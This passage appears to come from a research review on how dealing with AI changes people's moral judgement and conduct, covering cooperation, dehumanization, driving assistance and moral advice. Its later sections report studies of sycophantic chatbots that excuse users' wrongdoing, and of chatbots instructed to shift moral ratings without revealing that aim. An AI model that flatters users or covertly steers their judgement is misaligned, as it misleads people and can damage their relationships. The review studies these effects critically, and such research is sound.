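No group skipped the first game, so it is unclear whether ten rounds with a bot made people less cooperative or ten rounds with a supposed person made them more cooperative. For a firm that replaces human colleagues with AI agents, the comparison with a supposed person is the right one, because either effect would leave its staff less cooperative than they would be with human colleagues. The employee at the air-purifier firm used to write her product pages alone, so the right comparison for her would be with people who had no first partner.

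### Harsher about work, softer on wrongdoing

*People judge others more harshly after talking to bots* (Tey, Mazar and colleagues, 2024) examined how people judge a stranger's work rather than whether they cooperate. In two experiments with 1,261 people in total, participants worked with either an AI or someone called Alex for two and a half minutes to write a funny caption for a photo. The ten best captions had a chance of winning 25 dollars. Both partners were GPT-4, but Alex was instructed to write more like a person. Each participant then rated the caption "Im bearly full!", supposedly written by another participant called Taylor, from 1 to 10.

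People who thought they had worked with an AI rated Taylor lower than people who had worked with Alex did, by 0.24 standard deviations in the first experiment. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average person in the AI group was harsher than about 59 percent of the Alex group.

Tey and colleagues checked several other explanations for the gap in ratings. In the second experiment, participants rated the caption twice, once for Taylor to see and once only for the researchers. The gap was 0.24 standard deviations in the public rating and 0.21 in the private one, so people who had worked with Alex weren't just being more polite to Taylor's face. Another 946 people found the two groups' captions equally funny, which counts against the possibility that the AI group had seen better jokes and come to expect more. The two groups also didn't differ in how strongly they suspected that Taylor was a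 bot.

In the conversations, people were more demanding toward the AI than toward Alex (by about half a standard deviation), treated it more as a means to an end and showed less warmth, though they were about equally polite. Tey and colleagues think this demanding attitude carried over to Taylor and led to the lower ratings. That is plausible, but they observed the attitude and didn't vary it, so the ratings could have another cause.

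The employee at the air-purifier firm might spend a morning telling her agent to make a page shorter and punchier, and then review a junior colleague's draft. If the finding applies to her, she will be slightly harder on the draft than if she had spent the morning working with a person. This is a minor moral failing at most, and a low private rating of a bad pun may even be more honest than a high one. The result matters here mainly because it shows that people may carry a manner they adopt with a machine into their dealings with someone else, at least for a few minutes.

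Other experiments found that people became more lenient. *AI-induced indifference* (Zhang, Kyung and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 2,425 people. First, an AI or a human divided money or tasks unfairly. Participants received much less than a third party, according to co-author Chiara Longoni's summary, *After interacting with AI, our behavior toward people changes* (2025). They could then give up some of their own reward to punish a different human who had been unfair to someone else.

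| Experiment | Punished after an unfair AI | Punished after an unfair human | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.7% | 18.7% | 499 |
| 2a (a year before ChatGPT) | 77.8% | 87.7% | 401 |
| 2b (a year after ChatGPT) | 74.2% | 84.4% | 521 |
| 3 | 64.0% | 77.4% | 1,004 |

Punishment rates were much higher in the later experiments, perhaps because punishing the unfair player now also helped another player who had behaved fairly. In all four experiments, though, fewer people punished after an unfair AI, by 7 to 13 percentage points. The gap hardly changed after ChatGPT appeared, and it was widest in Experiment 3, where the first stage involved time instead of money and the second-stage choices had real consequences.

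Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to blame. People blamed the AI less than they blamed a human for the same unfair division, so they had less desire to see injustice punished. The researchers describe the result as indifference and suggest that an unfair AI can desensitise people to bad behaviour.

But the difference between the groups may come from anger at the unfair human rather than indifference caused by the AI. People who have just been cheated by another person may be more likely to punish the next unfair person they meet. In that case, the AI group punished at its usual rate and the human group at an unusually high one. Lower blame for the AI fits this explanation just as well. The experiments can't separate the two explanations because everyone in the first stage met either an unfair AI or an unfair human. A third group that went straight to the second stage would have helped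 by showing how often people usually punish.

If an AI scheduling tool gives someone all the bad shifts and she then tolerates a colleague's dishonesty, her tolerance is a new problem only if she would have objected without the bad shifts.

### Machines that seem to have feelings

Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI-induced dehumanization*, compared machines with other machines. They argue that when an AI seems to have feelings, people see it as closer to human but still credit it with less of a mind than a person, and that this comparison lowers their view of people.

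In the first study, 195 people watched a video of the humanoid robot Atlas either dancing or doing parkour. Those who saw the dance credited the robot with more of a mind. All participants then considered three plans for workers: shakes instead of meals, dormitories of tiny capsule rooms, and wristbands that track every movement. On a scale from 1 to 7, support for the plans averaged 3.04 among those who had seen the dance and 2.64 among those who had seen the parkour.

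These answers are closer to a measure of moral standards than any results from the experiments on cooperation or captions, because participants were judging how an employer may treat people. But both groups still tended to oppose the plans, and the 0.4-point difference, measured after a short video, may fade within hours.

Two further studies measured choices with real consequences. In one, 280 people read an article that presented AI as either emotionally gifted or emotionally limited. On a scale from 0 (an object with no intelligence) to 100 (a mature human), those who read that AI was gifted rated it at 41 and an average person at 78. Those who read that it was limited gave ratings of 27 and 83. Everyone then read about harsh conditions in Amazon's warehouses and chose between an Amazon and a Costco gift card, which they could win in a draw. In the first group, 65 percent chose Amazon,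 compared with 52 percent in the second.

In the other study, 331 people read about a virtual assistant for customer service. When the description emphasised how well it responded to customers' emotions, 37 percent gave up a 25-cent bonus to support the mental health of human service staff. When it emphasised summaries that saved customers from repeating themselves, 50 percent did.

Both choices have other possible explanations. An upbeat article about technology might make a technology company more appealing, whatever readers think of its workers. An assistant that soothes angry customers might make the human staff seem to need less support. Kim and McGill did find the predicted link between participants' views of people and their choices, but it was a correlation.

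Kim and McGill's best evidence comes from another study, in which some participants read that the robot could also see in infrared and X-ray, abilities no human has. Among participants who weren't told this, those who had seen the robot dance rated other people as less human than those who had seen it do parkour. Among those who were told, the difference reversed. This counts against the idea that an impressive machine simply makes people look inferior, because the more impressive robot should then have lowered the ratings further. They argue that the extra abilities marked the robot as a different kind of thing, so people no longer judged humans by it.

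In another study with 651 people, an AI therapist that responded to emotions slightly lowered participants' view of human beings, but a clever diagnostic program did not. Participants in all five studies watched or read about an AI rather than dealing with one themselves, so the findings concern the effect of how companies present their machines more than that of working with them.

Harrell and Traeger suggest that robots that show emotion may bring cooperation closer to the level seen between people. If people become less cooperative because they feel little empathy for a bot, a more humanlike one should do less harm. On Kim and McGill's account, it would do more harm. The design of a companion or customer-service agent could depend on which account is right, but neither team tested them against each other.

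### One mechanism or several

People in the caption experiments became stricter with a stranger, while those who had met an unfair AI were more lenient with a wrongdoer. A general loss of concern for people might explain both results. Someone who cares less about others might be readier to belittle Taylor's joke and less willing to pay to punish a person who wronged someone else. The drop in cooperation would also fit this explanation.

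The details fit this explanation less well. Participants rated the caption more harshly even when Taylor would never see the rating, so a wish to spare Taylor's feelings can't have been the main difference. Zhang and colleagues' evidence is about blame for the AI, not sympathy for the victim.

Perhaps people came to see others as more like machines, which might lead them to expect more output from others and blame them less when they do wrong. But Kim and McGill found this shift only for machines that seemed to have feelings, and the bot in the cooperation game was just a picture of a robot. Kim and McGill also cite research in which seeing people as less human made observers want to punish them more, the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues found.

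A more modest explanation is that people briefly continue whatever they were doing. They were demanding with the AI and stayed demanding with Taylor, and after not bothering to blame the AI, they didn't bother to blame the next wrongdoer either. This explanation fits every result, but partly because it is so loose that almost any similarity between the two stages would confirm it.

Researchers could make the test stricter by swapping the second tasks. People who had written captions with an AI would decide whether to punish an unfair stranger, and people whom an AI had treated unfairly would rate Taylor's joke. If concern for people falls in general, both groups should show less of it than comparison groups whose first partner was human. If people only continue what they were doing, the effects should mostly vanish, since writing captions gives people no practice at excusing unfairness. Until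 someone tries this, there is little reason to assume that the experiments all found the same effect.

### Machines placed between people

A machine can also affect how people treat one another while it is present. In *Vulnerable Robots Positively Shape Human Conversational Dynamics in a Human-Robot Team*, Traeger, Strohkorb Sebo and colleagues (2020) had 51 groups of three people play 30 rounds of a collaborative game with a robot. Depending on the group, the robot made a vulnerable remark at the end of a round, such as admitting a mistake, made a neutral remark, or said nothing. People in the groups with the vulnerable robot talked substantially more with one another, shared the conversation somewhat more equally and thought better of their group.

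This experiment is the clearest evidence that a machine can improve dealings between people. It doesn't contradict the partner-type effect, because every group had a robot and only its remarks differed. The robot was still in the room during the conversations, so the experiment doesn't show that its influence carries over to later ones. Talking more also isn't the same as acting more morally, though people who talk easily may find it easier to cooperate.

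Machines can also make consideration unnecessary. In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis, 2023), 300 people drove small robot cars over the internet. Two cars approached each other on a single-lane road, and each player earned up to 1.50 dollars per round for arriving quickly. A driver could give way by leaving the road, but this cut the car's speed by 75 percent. The same pair met ten times, so the considerate solution was to take turns.

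Suppose two drivers meet, and each gets 10 points for a clear run but loses 3 for giving way. If one gives way, she gets 7 and the other gets 10. If neither does, they crash and get nothing. Each does best by doing the opposite of the other, and they average 8.5 if they take turns giving way. Now suppose automatic steering swerves both cars at the last moment if neither driver gives way, and each loses only 2 points. Going straight then earns 10 if the other driver gives way and 8 if not, while giving way earns 7, so a selfish driver never gives way.

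Automatic braking, by contrast, stops the car in front of an obstacle but leaves the driver to decide what to do next. The researchers tested both kinds of assistance, separately and together. In half of the pairs, drivers could also send each other the messages "Go ahead" and "Thank you".

| Assistance | Rounds with turn-taking, no messages | Rounds with turn-taking, messages possible |
|---|---|---|
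| None | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Automatic braking | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Automatic steering | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 5.3% | 5.3% |

With braking assistance and no messages, one driver gave way to the other in 49 percent of rounds, compared with 35 percent without assistance. With steering assistance, the figure was 5 percent. Drivers with steering assistance also sent fewer messages, and often passed each other before they could read one.

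Most of this could be a sensible response to new payoffs, as in the example, but that doesn't fully explain the behavior of pairs with both kinds of assistance. For them, the forced stop and slow swerve again penalized going head-on, so taking turns would have given the best payoff, yet drivers who could send messages rarely took turns. Shirado and colleagues suggest that once a crash is impossible, people no longer feel that they share a problem with the other driver.

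It isn't obvious that anyone was wronged. Drivers with automatic steering earned more than any other group, including the pairs who took turns without it. But they lost a chance to show each other courtesy. People seem to value courtesy for its own sake, since drivers said they were more satisfied with a partner who had given way, regardless of their own earnings.

The researchers also switched the steering assistance off halfway through for 15 pairs. These drivers didn't start giving way significantly more often, while 15 other pairs who gained the assistance halfway stopped giving way almost at once. This suggests that consideration disappears faster than it returns. But with so few pairs, the study could have missed a moderate recovery. Each driver also still faced the same partner, who had never given way in the previous five rounds, and might have been considerate again with somebody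 new. A follow-up, *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism* (Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues, 2025), found that a real-world context made people communicate and reciprocate more, but that automatic steering outweighed this benefit when the two were combined.

### How people judge those who deal with machines

People carry habits from one partner to the next, but they also watch how others behave and may decide that conduct toward a machine doesn't count. *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms* (Makovi, Sargsyan and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies of this in a small artificial society, with 7,917 participants in total. A Helper can share money with a Beneficiary who has none. A Punisher can give up a quarter of her own money to take half from a Helper who kept everything. A Trustor sees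 how one of these players behaved, then decides how much money to entrust to that player. Bots could fill any role except Trustor.

Among human Helpers, 86 percent shared with a human and 59 percent with a bot. Punishers penalised 48 percent of Helpers who kept everything when paired with a human, but only 27 percent of those who did so with a bot. Trustors sent 14 percent of their money to Helpers who had refused a human and 27 percent to those who had refused a bot.

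Being mean to a machine therefore hurt a person's reputation, though less than being mean to a human did. Helpers who had shared with a bot received 63 percent of the Trustors' money, far more than those who had refused to share with one. Trustors evidently took conduct toward a machine as some indication of how a person would treat them. When Makovi and colleagues asked participants to explain their decisions, 47 percent mentioned principles such as morality if everyone involved was human, compared with 21 percent if the Beneficiary was a bot.

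When a bot had refused to share with a human, punishers penalised it 42 percent of the time, not clearly less than the 48 percent for humans. This result fits poorly with the claim that people let an AI off lightly. People may be willing to enforce a rule against a machine even if they don't think it deserves blame. They may also punish to impress the Trustor, who could be watching and tended to reward punishment.

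Stating the rules might help if the problem is partly that nobody knows what they are. In one experiment, Makovi and colleagues told Trustors that most people thought Helpers should share. Helpers who shared with a bot gained 46 percentage points of trust over those who refused, compared with 37 points without the message. A different experiment found a similar gain for bots that shared with people, but neither result appeared in the other experiment. The analyses also included only people who believed the message. A firm could reasonably try stating a norm, since doing so takes little effort, but the evidence that it works is weak.

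A machine's misconduct may also change what people think of machines without changing what they think of people. In *The AI Double Standard* (2025), Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis had some participants read about an assistant that installed harmful software at work to have an excuse for falling behind. Its colleagues got the blame for poor performance. Others read about an assistant that installed ordinary software. In the second of two experiments, which had 684 participants, the assistant was either an AI or a human.

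After reading about the bad AI, people rated AIs in general as more likely to act immorally, at 3.6 on a 1-to-7 scale compared with 2.5 after reading about the harmless AI. Reading about a bad human hardly changed the same rating for humans in general (4.2 compared with 4.1). In the first experiment, where participants rated human assistants as a group rather than humans in general, one bad human assistant did lower their opinion of the rest. Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see humans as varied but AIs as much alike.

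People thus seem to hold an AI's wrongdoing against other AIs, which might keep a dishonest agent from damaging their view of people. Yet in the cooperation game, a bot's defections affected how players treated a human stranger about as much as a supposed person's defections did. Both findings could hold if people distinguish machines from humans when asked for their opinion, but not when deciding quickly what to do next. The difference could equally come from the methods, since players lose money when a partner defects, while people reading a story about a misbehaving assistant lose nothing.

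### Limits of the short experiments

Participants usually met the new person within minutes, in the same online session. Harrell and Traeger's first experiment took people about ten minutes in total, and their second took about thirteen. Tey and colleagues had people rate Taylor's caption immediately after the joint task, and they call for future work on how long the effect lasts. A mood, an expectation or a manner of speaking could last that long without any change in what a person considers acceptable. Finding out whether anything builds up over months would need different studies.

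The stakes were also small. Participants could gain or lose a few dollars, a place in a prize draw or 25 cents. Some people who would be careless with a stranger's bonus might still take care when a stranger's job was at risk. The experiments are therefore a poor guide to fraud, but they may represent curt messages and grudging favours quite well, because much everyday inconsiderateness does the victim about as little harm as these choices did.

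Most participants were Americans who take part in online studies for money. This could matter more than usual here, because people in Japan cooperated with an AI as much as with a human in the experiments comparing Japan with the United States. If the carry-over starts with people caring less about a machine than about a person, it might be weak or absent where they don't. Harrell and Traeger list cultural background among the factors future work should measure.

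Finally, in the experiments on cooperation and captions, the partners differed mainly in what participants believed about them. This helps isolate the effect of partner type, but it also makes the results depend on how firmly participants held those beliefs. When Harrell and Traeger asked participants on a seven-point scale whether their first partner had been a real person, people in the bot group scored only about 2 points lower than the others. Many in the "person" group must have doubted that their partner was real, or many in the bot group must have suspected a human. The true effect of believing that a partner is a machine could therefore be larger than the measured one.

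The labels also leave out most of what makes an AI agent different from a colleague. The bot in the cooperation game couldn't speak, and Harrell and Traeger point out that an AI that can talk may have different effects, since communication generally helps people cooperate. GPT-4 could talk, but it behaved almost the same under both labels. A real agent is available at any hour, never asks for a favour in return and rewrites the same page repeatedly without complaint. If people come to expect this from their colleagues, experiments that gave both partners the same behaviour would not have detected it.

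## When an AI advises, approves or argues

Chatbots now discuss right and wrong with people every day, unlike the machines in the carry-over experiments, which played games, wrote captions and divided money. The employee at the air-purifier firm could ask a chatbot whether "up to 99 percent" is a fair claim. It might advise her to keep the line because it sells, assure her that she has done nothing wrong, or argue that buyers expect some exaggeration. Researchers have tested all three kinds of influence, and most recorded what people thought was right as well as what they did or meant to do.

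### Advice to cheat and advice to be honest

Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023), in *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, tested advice with the die-roll task. They asked 367 people to write advice for strangers who would do the task in private and earn between 50 pence and £3. Some writers could earn a bonus if their reader reported honestly, and the others if their reader reported a six. The researchers then trained GPT-J, a small open language model, on these texts and had it write both kinds of advice. They checked the texts for quality and kept 80, half written by people and half by the model.

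Another 1,817 people read one of the texts, or none, and reported a die roll. Some readers knew whether a person or an AI had written their text, while others knew only that each was equally likely. The table below shows the average rolls reported when readers didn't know the source. Its last column compares them with 3.5, the average expected if everyone reports honestly.

| Advice | Average report | Share of possible gain from lying |
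|---|---|---|
| None | 3.98 | 19% |
| To be honest, from an AI | 4.00 | 20% |
| To be honest, from a person | 3.92 | 17% |
| To cheat, from an AI | 4.59 | 44% |
| To cheat, from a person | 4.58 | 43% |

Advice to cheat more than doubled the gain from lying, whether a person or an AI wrote it, while advice to be honest had no detectable effect. Knowing that the advice came from an AI made no difference, since readers who knew this still reported 4.61 on average after advice to cheat. Readers who weren't told the source guessed it correctly 401 times out of 803, no better than chance. The AI, GPT-J, was weak by today's standards and readers couldn't ask it questions, so a current chatbot might well be more persuasive.

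Leib and colleagues think that advice to cheat gives people an excuse, which would explain why it affects behaviour more than advice to be honest does. People who are tempted by the £3 but uneasy about lying can use an excuse, but a reminder that lying is wrong is no use to someone who has already decided to lie.

After reporting, participants rated from 0 to 100 how acceptable it is to report a higher number than the one rolled. Among those who knew the source of their advice, people who had read advice to cheat rated this as more appropriate (34 compared with 26) and more justifiable (41 compared with 28) than people who had read advice to be honest. They also thought it was more common. The ratings were much the same for AI and human advice.

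This could reflect a lower moral standard, but there are two other possible explanations. People gave the ratings after the die roll, so some who had just lied may have called lying justifiable to excuse themselves, in which case their conduct got worse before their judgement did. The comparison is also between advice to cheat and advice to be honest, so the honest advice might have made people stricter, rather than the advice to cheat making them more lenient. If so, the honest advice changed what people thought of lying without changing how much they lied.

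### Moral advice that contradicts itself

People know that lying about a die roll is dishonest, but they disagree about whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) studied advice on the second question in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*. Two weeks after ChatGPT's release in 2022, they asked it the question several times in different words. It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it.

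The researchers showed each participant one of these answers, then asked them to judge a version of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone intervenes. In one version, the person can divert the trolley onto a track where it will kill one. In the other, they can push a large stranger off a bridge to stop it. Participants tended to agree with the answer they had read, and in the bridge version the advice reversed the majority's verdict. The advice had almost the same effect whether the researchers attributed it to ChatGPT or to a human-sounding "moral advisor".

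Eighty percent of participants said they would have made the same judgement without the advice, but only 67 percent thought other participants would have. Many of the 80 percent must have been wrong about themselves. The researchers had assigned the advice at random, so the groups should have started with similar views, yet the judgements people said they would have made without the advice still depended on which advice they had read.

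These results cover 767 of the 1,851 people recruited, because the researchers left out everyone who couldn't afterwards identify both the advice and its source. People who had barely read the advice were probably less influenced by it, so the effect in the full group may have been smaller.

There are serious moral reasons on both sides of the trolley problem, so switching sides doesn't mean lowering one's standards. But the experiment suggests that people may not notice when their judgement has shifted, so a survey that asks chatbot users whether AI has changed their morals would miss much of any change. The advice can also change direction when a company updates its model. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* found that from one version to the next, ChatGPT's advice on these two dilemmas became more utilitarian, meaning more in favour of sacrificing one person to save several.

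### How often AI takes the user's side

People often consult a chatbot after they have acted, when they may want approval more than advice. Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter the user beyond what the facts warrant. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 language models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, they report that the models affirmed what a user had done or planned to do 49 percent more often than humans did.

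The researchers tested the models on three sets of messages. The first was 3,027 general requests for advice. Human respondents affirmed the user's action 39 percent of the time, and the models' rate was 48 percent higher. The second was 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where readers had voted against the poster, and the models sided with the poster in 51 percent of them. The third was 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document. The models endorsed 47 percent of these.

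The average of 48, 51 and 47 is about 49, so the headline number appears to be a difference in percentage points, not a ratio. If so, the models affirmed roughly 87 percent of the actions in the general requests, and people affirmed 39 percent. The human rate for the forum posts is zero only because the researchers chose posts that readers had condemned. The 51 percent is therefore the rate at which the models excuse people whom others blame, and it doesn't mean that they misjudge half of all quarrels.

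The models are no longer the newest. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported changes to reduce sycophancy, but later tests still found a good deal of it in GPT-5's personal advice.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), researchers instructed a chatbot to be strongly sycophantic and gave it 1,591 quarrels, each described once from each side. In 63 percent of them, it told both parties that they were not at fault. Ordinary chatbots don't work under such an instruction, so the figure is a poor guide to how often they do this. But it shows why an AI's approval can be worthless as evidence that someone was not at fault, since the same chatbot might also clear the other person.

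### What approval does to the user

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments on how approval affects people, with 2,405 participants in total. In two of them, participants imagined being in a quarrel in which Reddit readers had blamed them, and read one reply that either took their side or criticised them. In the third, they recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they thought they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising or changing their behaviour.

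| Experiment | Participants | Rise in feeling in the right | Fall in willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | 2.04 points (62%) | 1.45 points (28%) |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | 1.53 points (43%) | 1.03 points (21%) |
| Real quarrel, live chat | 800 | 1.04 points (25%) | 0.49 points (10%) |

The figures compare people who received approval with people who received criticism. The live chat is the best guide to ordinary use, and its effects were the smallest, perhaps because people knew far more about their own quarrel than the chatbot did. Participants also wrote letters to the other person. After criticism, 75 percent of the letters contained an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 50 percent after approval. Writing an unsent letter takes more effort than choosing a number on a scale, though it is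 not quite the same as apologising.

The partner's conduct affected people equally whether they believed the replies came from a human or an AI, although they trusted the supposed human more and rated its replies more highly. On this evidence, the danger of AI approval is that it is so plentiful. A friend who always takes one's side has the same influence but is available less often.

A larger difficulty is that the experiments had no neutral group, so they cannot show how much of the difference came from approval and how much from criticism. A woman might rate herself at 4 without advice. If approval raises her rating to 5 and criticism leaves it at 4, approval has made her less self-critical. If approval leaves it at 4 and criticism lowers it to 3, approval has had no effect, and criticism has made her more willing to see her own part in the quarrel. The difference is one point in both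 cases. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that people often took supposedly neutral replies as approval.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, made a neutral chatbot by having a second AI step remove approving language from its replies. In one experiment, 1,099 people considered a conflict after talking with either this chatbot or a sycophantic one. Those who had talked with the sycophantic one didn't blame the other person more or take that person's perspective less. Blame and perspective-taking are different measures from feeling in the right, so this doesn't refute the *Science* paper, but it makes it more likely that some of the difference in that paper came from the criticism.

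Shaoshuai Meng, a biologist at Peking University, raised another objection in a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*. *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026) recounts that Meng doubted Reddit comments and expert answers were the right human baseline, because people in real relationships flatter one another too. Cheng and colleagues replied that no single baseline fits a system that people use as an adviser, an editor and an assistant. They had chosen outsiders with no stake in the quarrel because users often see AI as neutral, and they got similar results using judgements from paid online workers. They left open whether close friends would agree with the user more or less than strangers do.

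Meng's point affects the claim that AI is more sycophantic than people. If the employee would otherwise have asked a loyal friend, the chatbot may be no worse. The three experiments compared approving replies with critical ones and needed no human baseline, so Meng's point doesn't affect them.

### Warning people about flattery

Warning users that a chatbot is sycophantic seems to change their view of the chatbot more than their view of themselves. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people talked to a sycophantic chatbot about a real conflict. Some saw a banner throughout the conversation warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. Others saw a stronger version, which added that this can damage relationships and well-being. Both warnings made people trust the chatbot's integrity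 slightly less. Neither made them significantly less sure that they were in the right or significantly more willing to repair the relationship.

The warnings may still have had a small benefit. People who saw them felt less in the right by 0.08 or 0.09 standard deviations, with margins of error that reached about 0.2. The researchers had decided beforehand that an effect below 0.15 would be too small to matter. Even so, a warning clearly doesn't solve the problem. Knowing that the source was an AI didn't protect people from bad advice in the die-roll and trolley experiments either.

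One reason may be that users can accept a general warning that the chatbot flatters people and still think it is right this time.

### Excusing oneself or lowering the standard

Someone can feel more in the right about a quarrel without changing their moral standards. Suppose a man left a friend out of a weekend trip. He thinks it is wrong to exclude people without good reason, and he still thinks so after talking to a chatbot. But the chatbot told him that he needed a rest from the friend's complaints, and he now counts this as a good reason. He has changed his mind only about the facts of his own case, or about how much they count.

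The experiments on approval can't distinguish a lower moral standard from greater leniency toward oneself, because participants judged only their own conduct, real or imagined. It would help if, after the conversation, participants also judged a stranger who had done the same thing. If approval had lowered their standard, they should excuse the stranger too. If they excused only themselves, approval would have made them more self-serving, which is a different moral failing.

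In the air-purifier case, if a chatbot persuades the employee that her own "up to 99 percent" claim is fair because the test conditions were unusual, she may still object when a rival makes the same kind of claim. If it instead persuades her that such claims are fair in general, she won't object to anyone's, and she would make a poor reviewer of other people's pages.

### Arguing a rating up or down

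Teng and colleagues did ask people to judge others. Their participants, recruited at the University of Hong Kong, rated the immorality of eight scenes from 1 to 9. In one, a teacher hits a pupil on the hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. After each rating, participants talked with a chatbot for five minutes and rated the scene again. For four scenes, the chatbot discussed the scene and tried to shift the rating. For the other four, a different chatbot discussed a harmless topic, such as whether cats are better than dogs.

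The direction of the chatbot's argument depended on the participant's first rating. If the rating was above 5, the chatbot argued for leniency, bringing up things like the wrongdoer's motives or the pressure on them. If it was below 5, the chatbot argued for strictness, bringing up things like foreseeable harm or better options the wrongdoer had ignored. For ratings of exactly 5, it picked a direction at random. It was instructed never to reveal the aim or ask anyone to change a rating.

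Forty-seven people rated the scenes again about two weeks later. For the scenes where the chatbot had argued for leniency, their average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98 and was 6.81 at the follow-up. For the scenes followed by small talk, it did not change significantly (5.58, then 5.55, then 5.38).

Only 26 of these people had also rated a scene low enough to hear arguments for strictness. Their ratings of those scenes rose from 3.19 to 4.44, and then to 4.67. Arguments for leniency at first moved the same 26 people's ratings by 0.39 points, about a third as much as arguments for strictness did.

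Punishment ratings did not fall after the chatbot argued for leniency. They did rise after it argued for strictness, but only at the follow-up. Teng and colleagues note that they had told the chatbot to try to change judgements of immorality, not punishment.

### Regression to the mean

Regression to the mean is a reason to be careful with these results. When researchers select unusually high ratings and measure again, the new ratings tend to be lower even if nothing has happened in between.

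For example, suppose that everyone's settled view of a scene is 5, but that mood and chance make people answer 3, 5 or 7, each equally often. The chatbot argues for leniency with everyone who answered 7. If these people rate the scene again on another day, a third of them will answer 3, a third 5 and a third 7. Their average is now

(3 + 5 + 7) / 3 = 5,

a fall of two points without any persuasion. In the same way, the people who answered 3 will appear to have become stricter by two points.

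A comparison with all of the small-talk control scenes can't rule this out. Those scenes mix high, middling and low first ratings, so the falls and rises cancel out and the average stays near 5. The control scenes started at an average of 5.58 and the leniency scenes at 7.48, so the control average would be expected to stay flat whether or not the chatbot persuaded anyone.

Teng and colleagues therefore split the control scenes into those that people had first rated above 5 and those they had rated below 5. Immediately after the conversations, ratings had changed only for the scenes that the chatbot had argued about. The difference was clear for strictness (p = 0.008) and only just significant for leniency (p = 0.045). Regression to the mean therefore probably doesn't explain the immediate effect. People probably remembered the number they had given five minutes earlier and repeated it unless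 they had a reason to change it.

The two-week result is less secure. Between the second rating and the follow-up, ratings fell significantly for control scenes that had first been rated high, which Teng and colleagues attribute to regression to the mean. The ratings that the chatbot had argued down stayed about the same, which the researchers take as evidence that the persuasion lasted. But the gap between the two groups shrank, so some of the original effect may have worn off while regression to the mean hid the loss. To show how much was left, the researchers would have to compare the first and final ratings of both groups directly, which they don't report doing. Their suggestion that the effect grew stronger over the two weeks is therefore doubtful.

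Splitting the control scenes doesn't solve another problem. The chatbot always argued for the side of the scale opposite the participant's first answer. Five minutes of balanced discussion might have had a similar effect, because thinking about a scene from several angles can make an extreme opinion more moderate. The control conversations were about topics such as pets, so nobody discussed a scene with a chatbot that wasn't trying to change their mind.

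The study tested judgements that were easy to shift. The researchers deliberately chose scenes that people found moderately wrong, and in a pilot study people's average confidence in their judgements of these scenes was only about 4 to 5 out of 9. Five minutes of argument can evidently shift a loosely held opinion, but the study doesn't show whether it would shift a firm belief, such as that inventing a customer's testimonial is fraud. And because participants rated the same eight scenes each time, it doesn't show whether someone who had become more lenient about the teacher with the ruler would also be more lenient about a parent who slaps a child.

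### Making people stricter

A better test of lasting influence would assign the direction of the argument at random, as *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* did in the three-wave experiment with 124 people. One chatbot reasoned from moral rules, such as a ban on harming the innocent, and the other from overall consequences. Each participant discussed 20 dilemmas with one of them, regardless of their answers the week before. Regression to the mean should then affect both groups equally, so it can't produce a difference between them.

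To measure people's leanings, the researchers compared two kinds of dilemma. In ten of them, a harmful act brings about a greater good, and in the other ten it doesn't. Someone who cares only about consequences will accept the harm in the first ten and reject it in the rest. If a person rejects 90 percent of the harms that bring no greater good and 60 percent of those that do, her leaning towards consequences is

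0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3,

and her leaning towards rules is the share of useful harms she rejects, divided by what is left over:

0.6 / (1 − 0.3) ≈ 0.86.

Each chatbot moved people towards its own way of reasoning. Right after the discussions, the groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in how strongly they favoured rules and by 0.98 in how strongly they favoured consequences. Two weeks later, when people answered alone, these differences had shrunk to 0.53 and 0.73. The dilemmas were the same each time, so participants may have remembered some of their earlier answers.

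A second experiment, with 274 Americans, looked at questions that the chatbots hadn't raised. After discussing the dilemmas with a chatbot or answering them alone, participants judged 11 proposed policies, including compulsory organ donation and legal euthanasia. The rule-based chatbot strengthened people's leaning towards rules, and those with a stronger leaning were less inclined to vote for any of the policies. The link between leaning and voting is a correlation, so it is weaker evidence than the chatbot's effect on leaning. But it suggests that discussing imaginary dilemmas can affect how people judge real issues, as one would expect if a general standard had changed.

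A stricter moral view is not always a better one. A person who comes to oppose euthanasia after talking to a chatbot has a stricter view of killing, and many people would say a worse one. The result is more welcome on issues such as fraud or bullying, where nearly everyone agrees which direction is better. Together with the rise in Teng and colleagues' lowest ratings, it is reasonable evidence that AI can raise moral standards by arguing for strictness, as well as lower them.

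Raising a standard doesn't guarantee better conduct. In the die-roll experiment, people who had read advice to be honest lied as much as people who had read nothing. A short text may be too weak, and a discussion in which the AI answers objections might do better. But people who are about to make money by lying may already know it is wrong, in which case an argument for strictness would help mainly when someone has overlooked a harm. The employee might never have considered that a buyer with asthma could rely on the 99 percent, and a chatbot that mentioned this could change both her view and the page.

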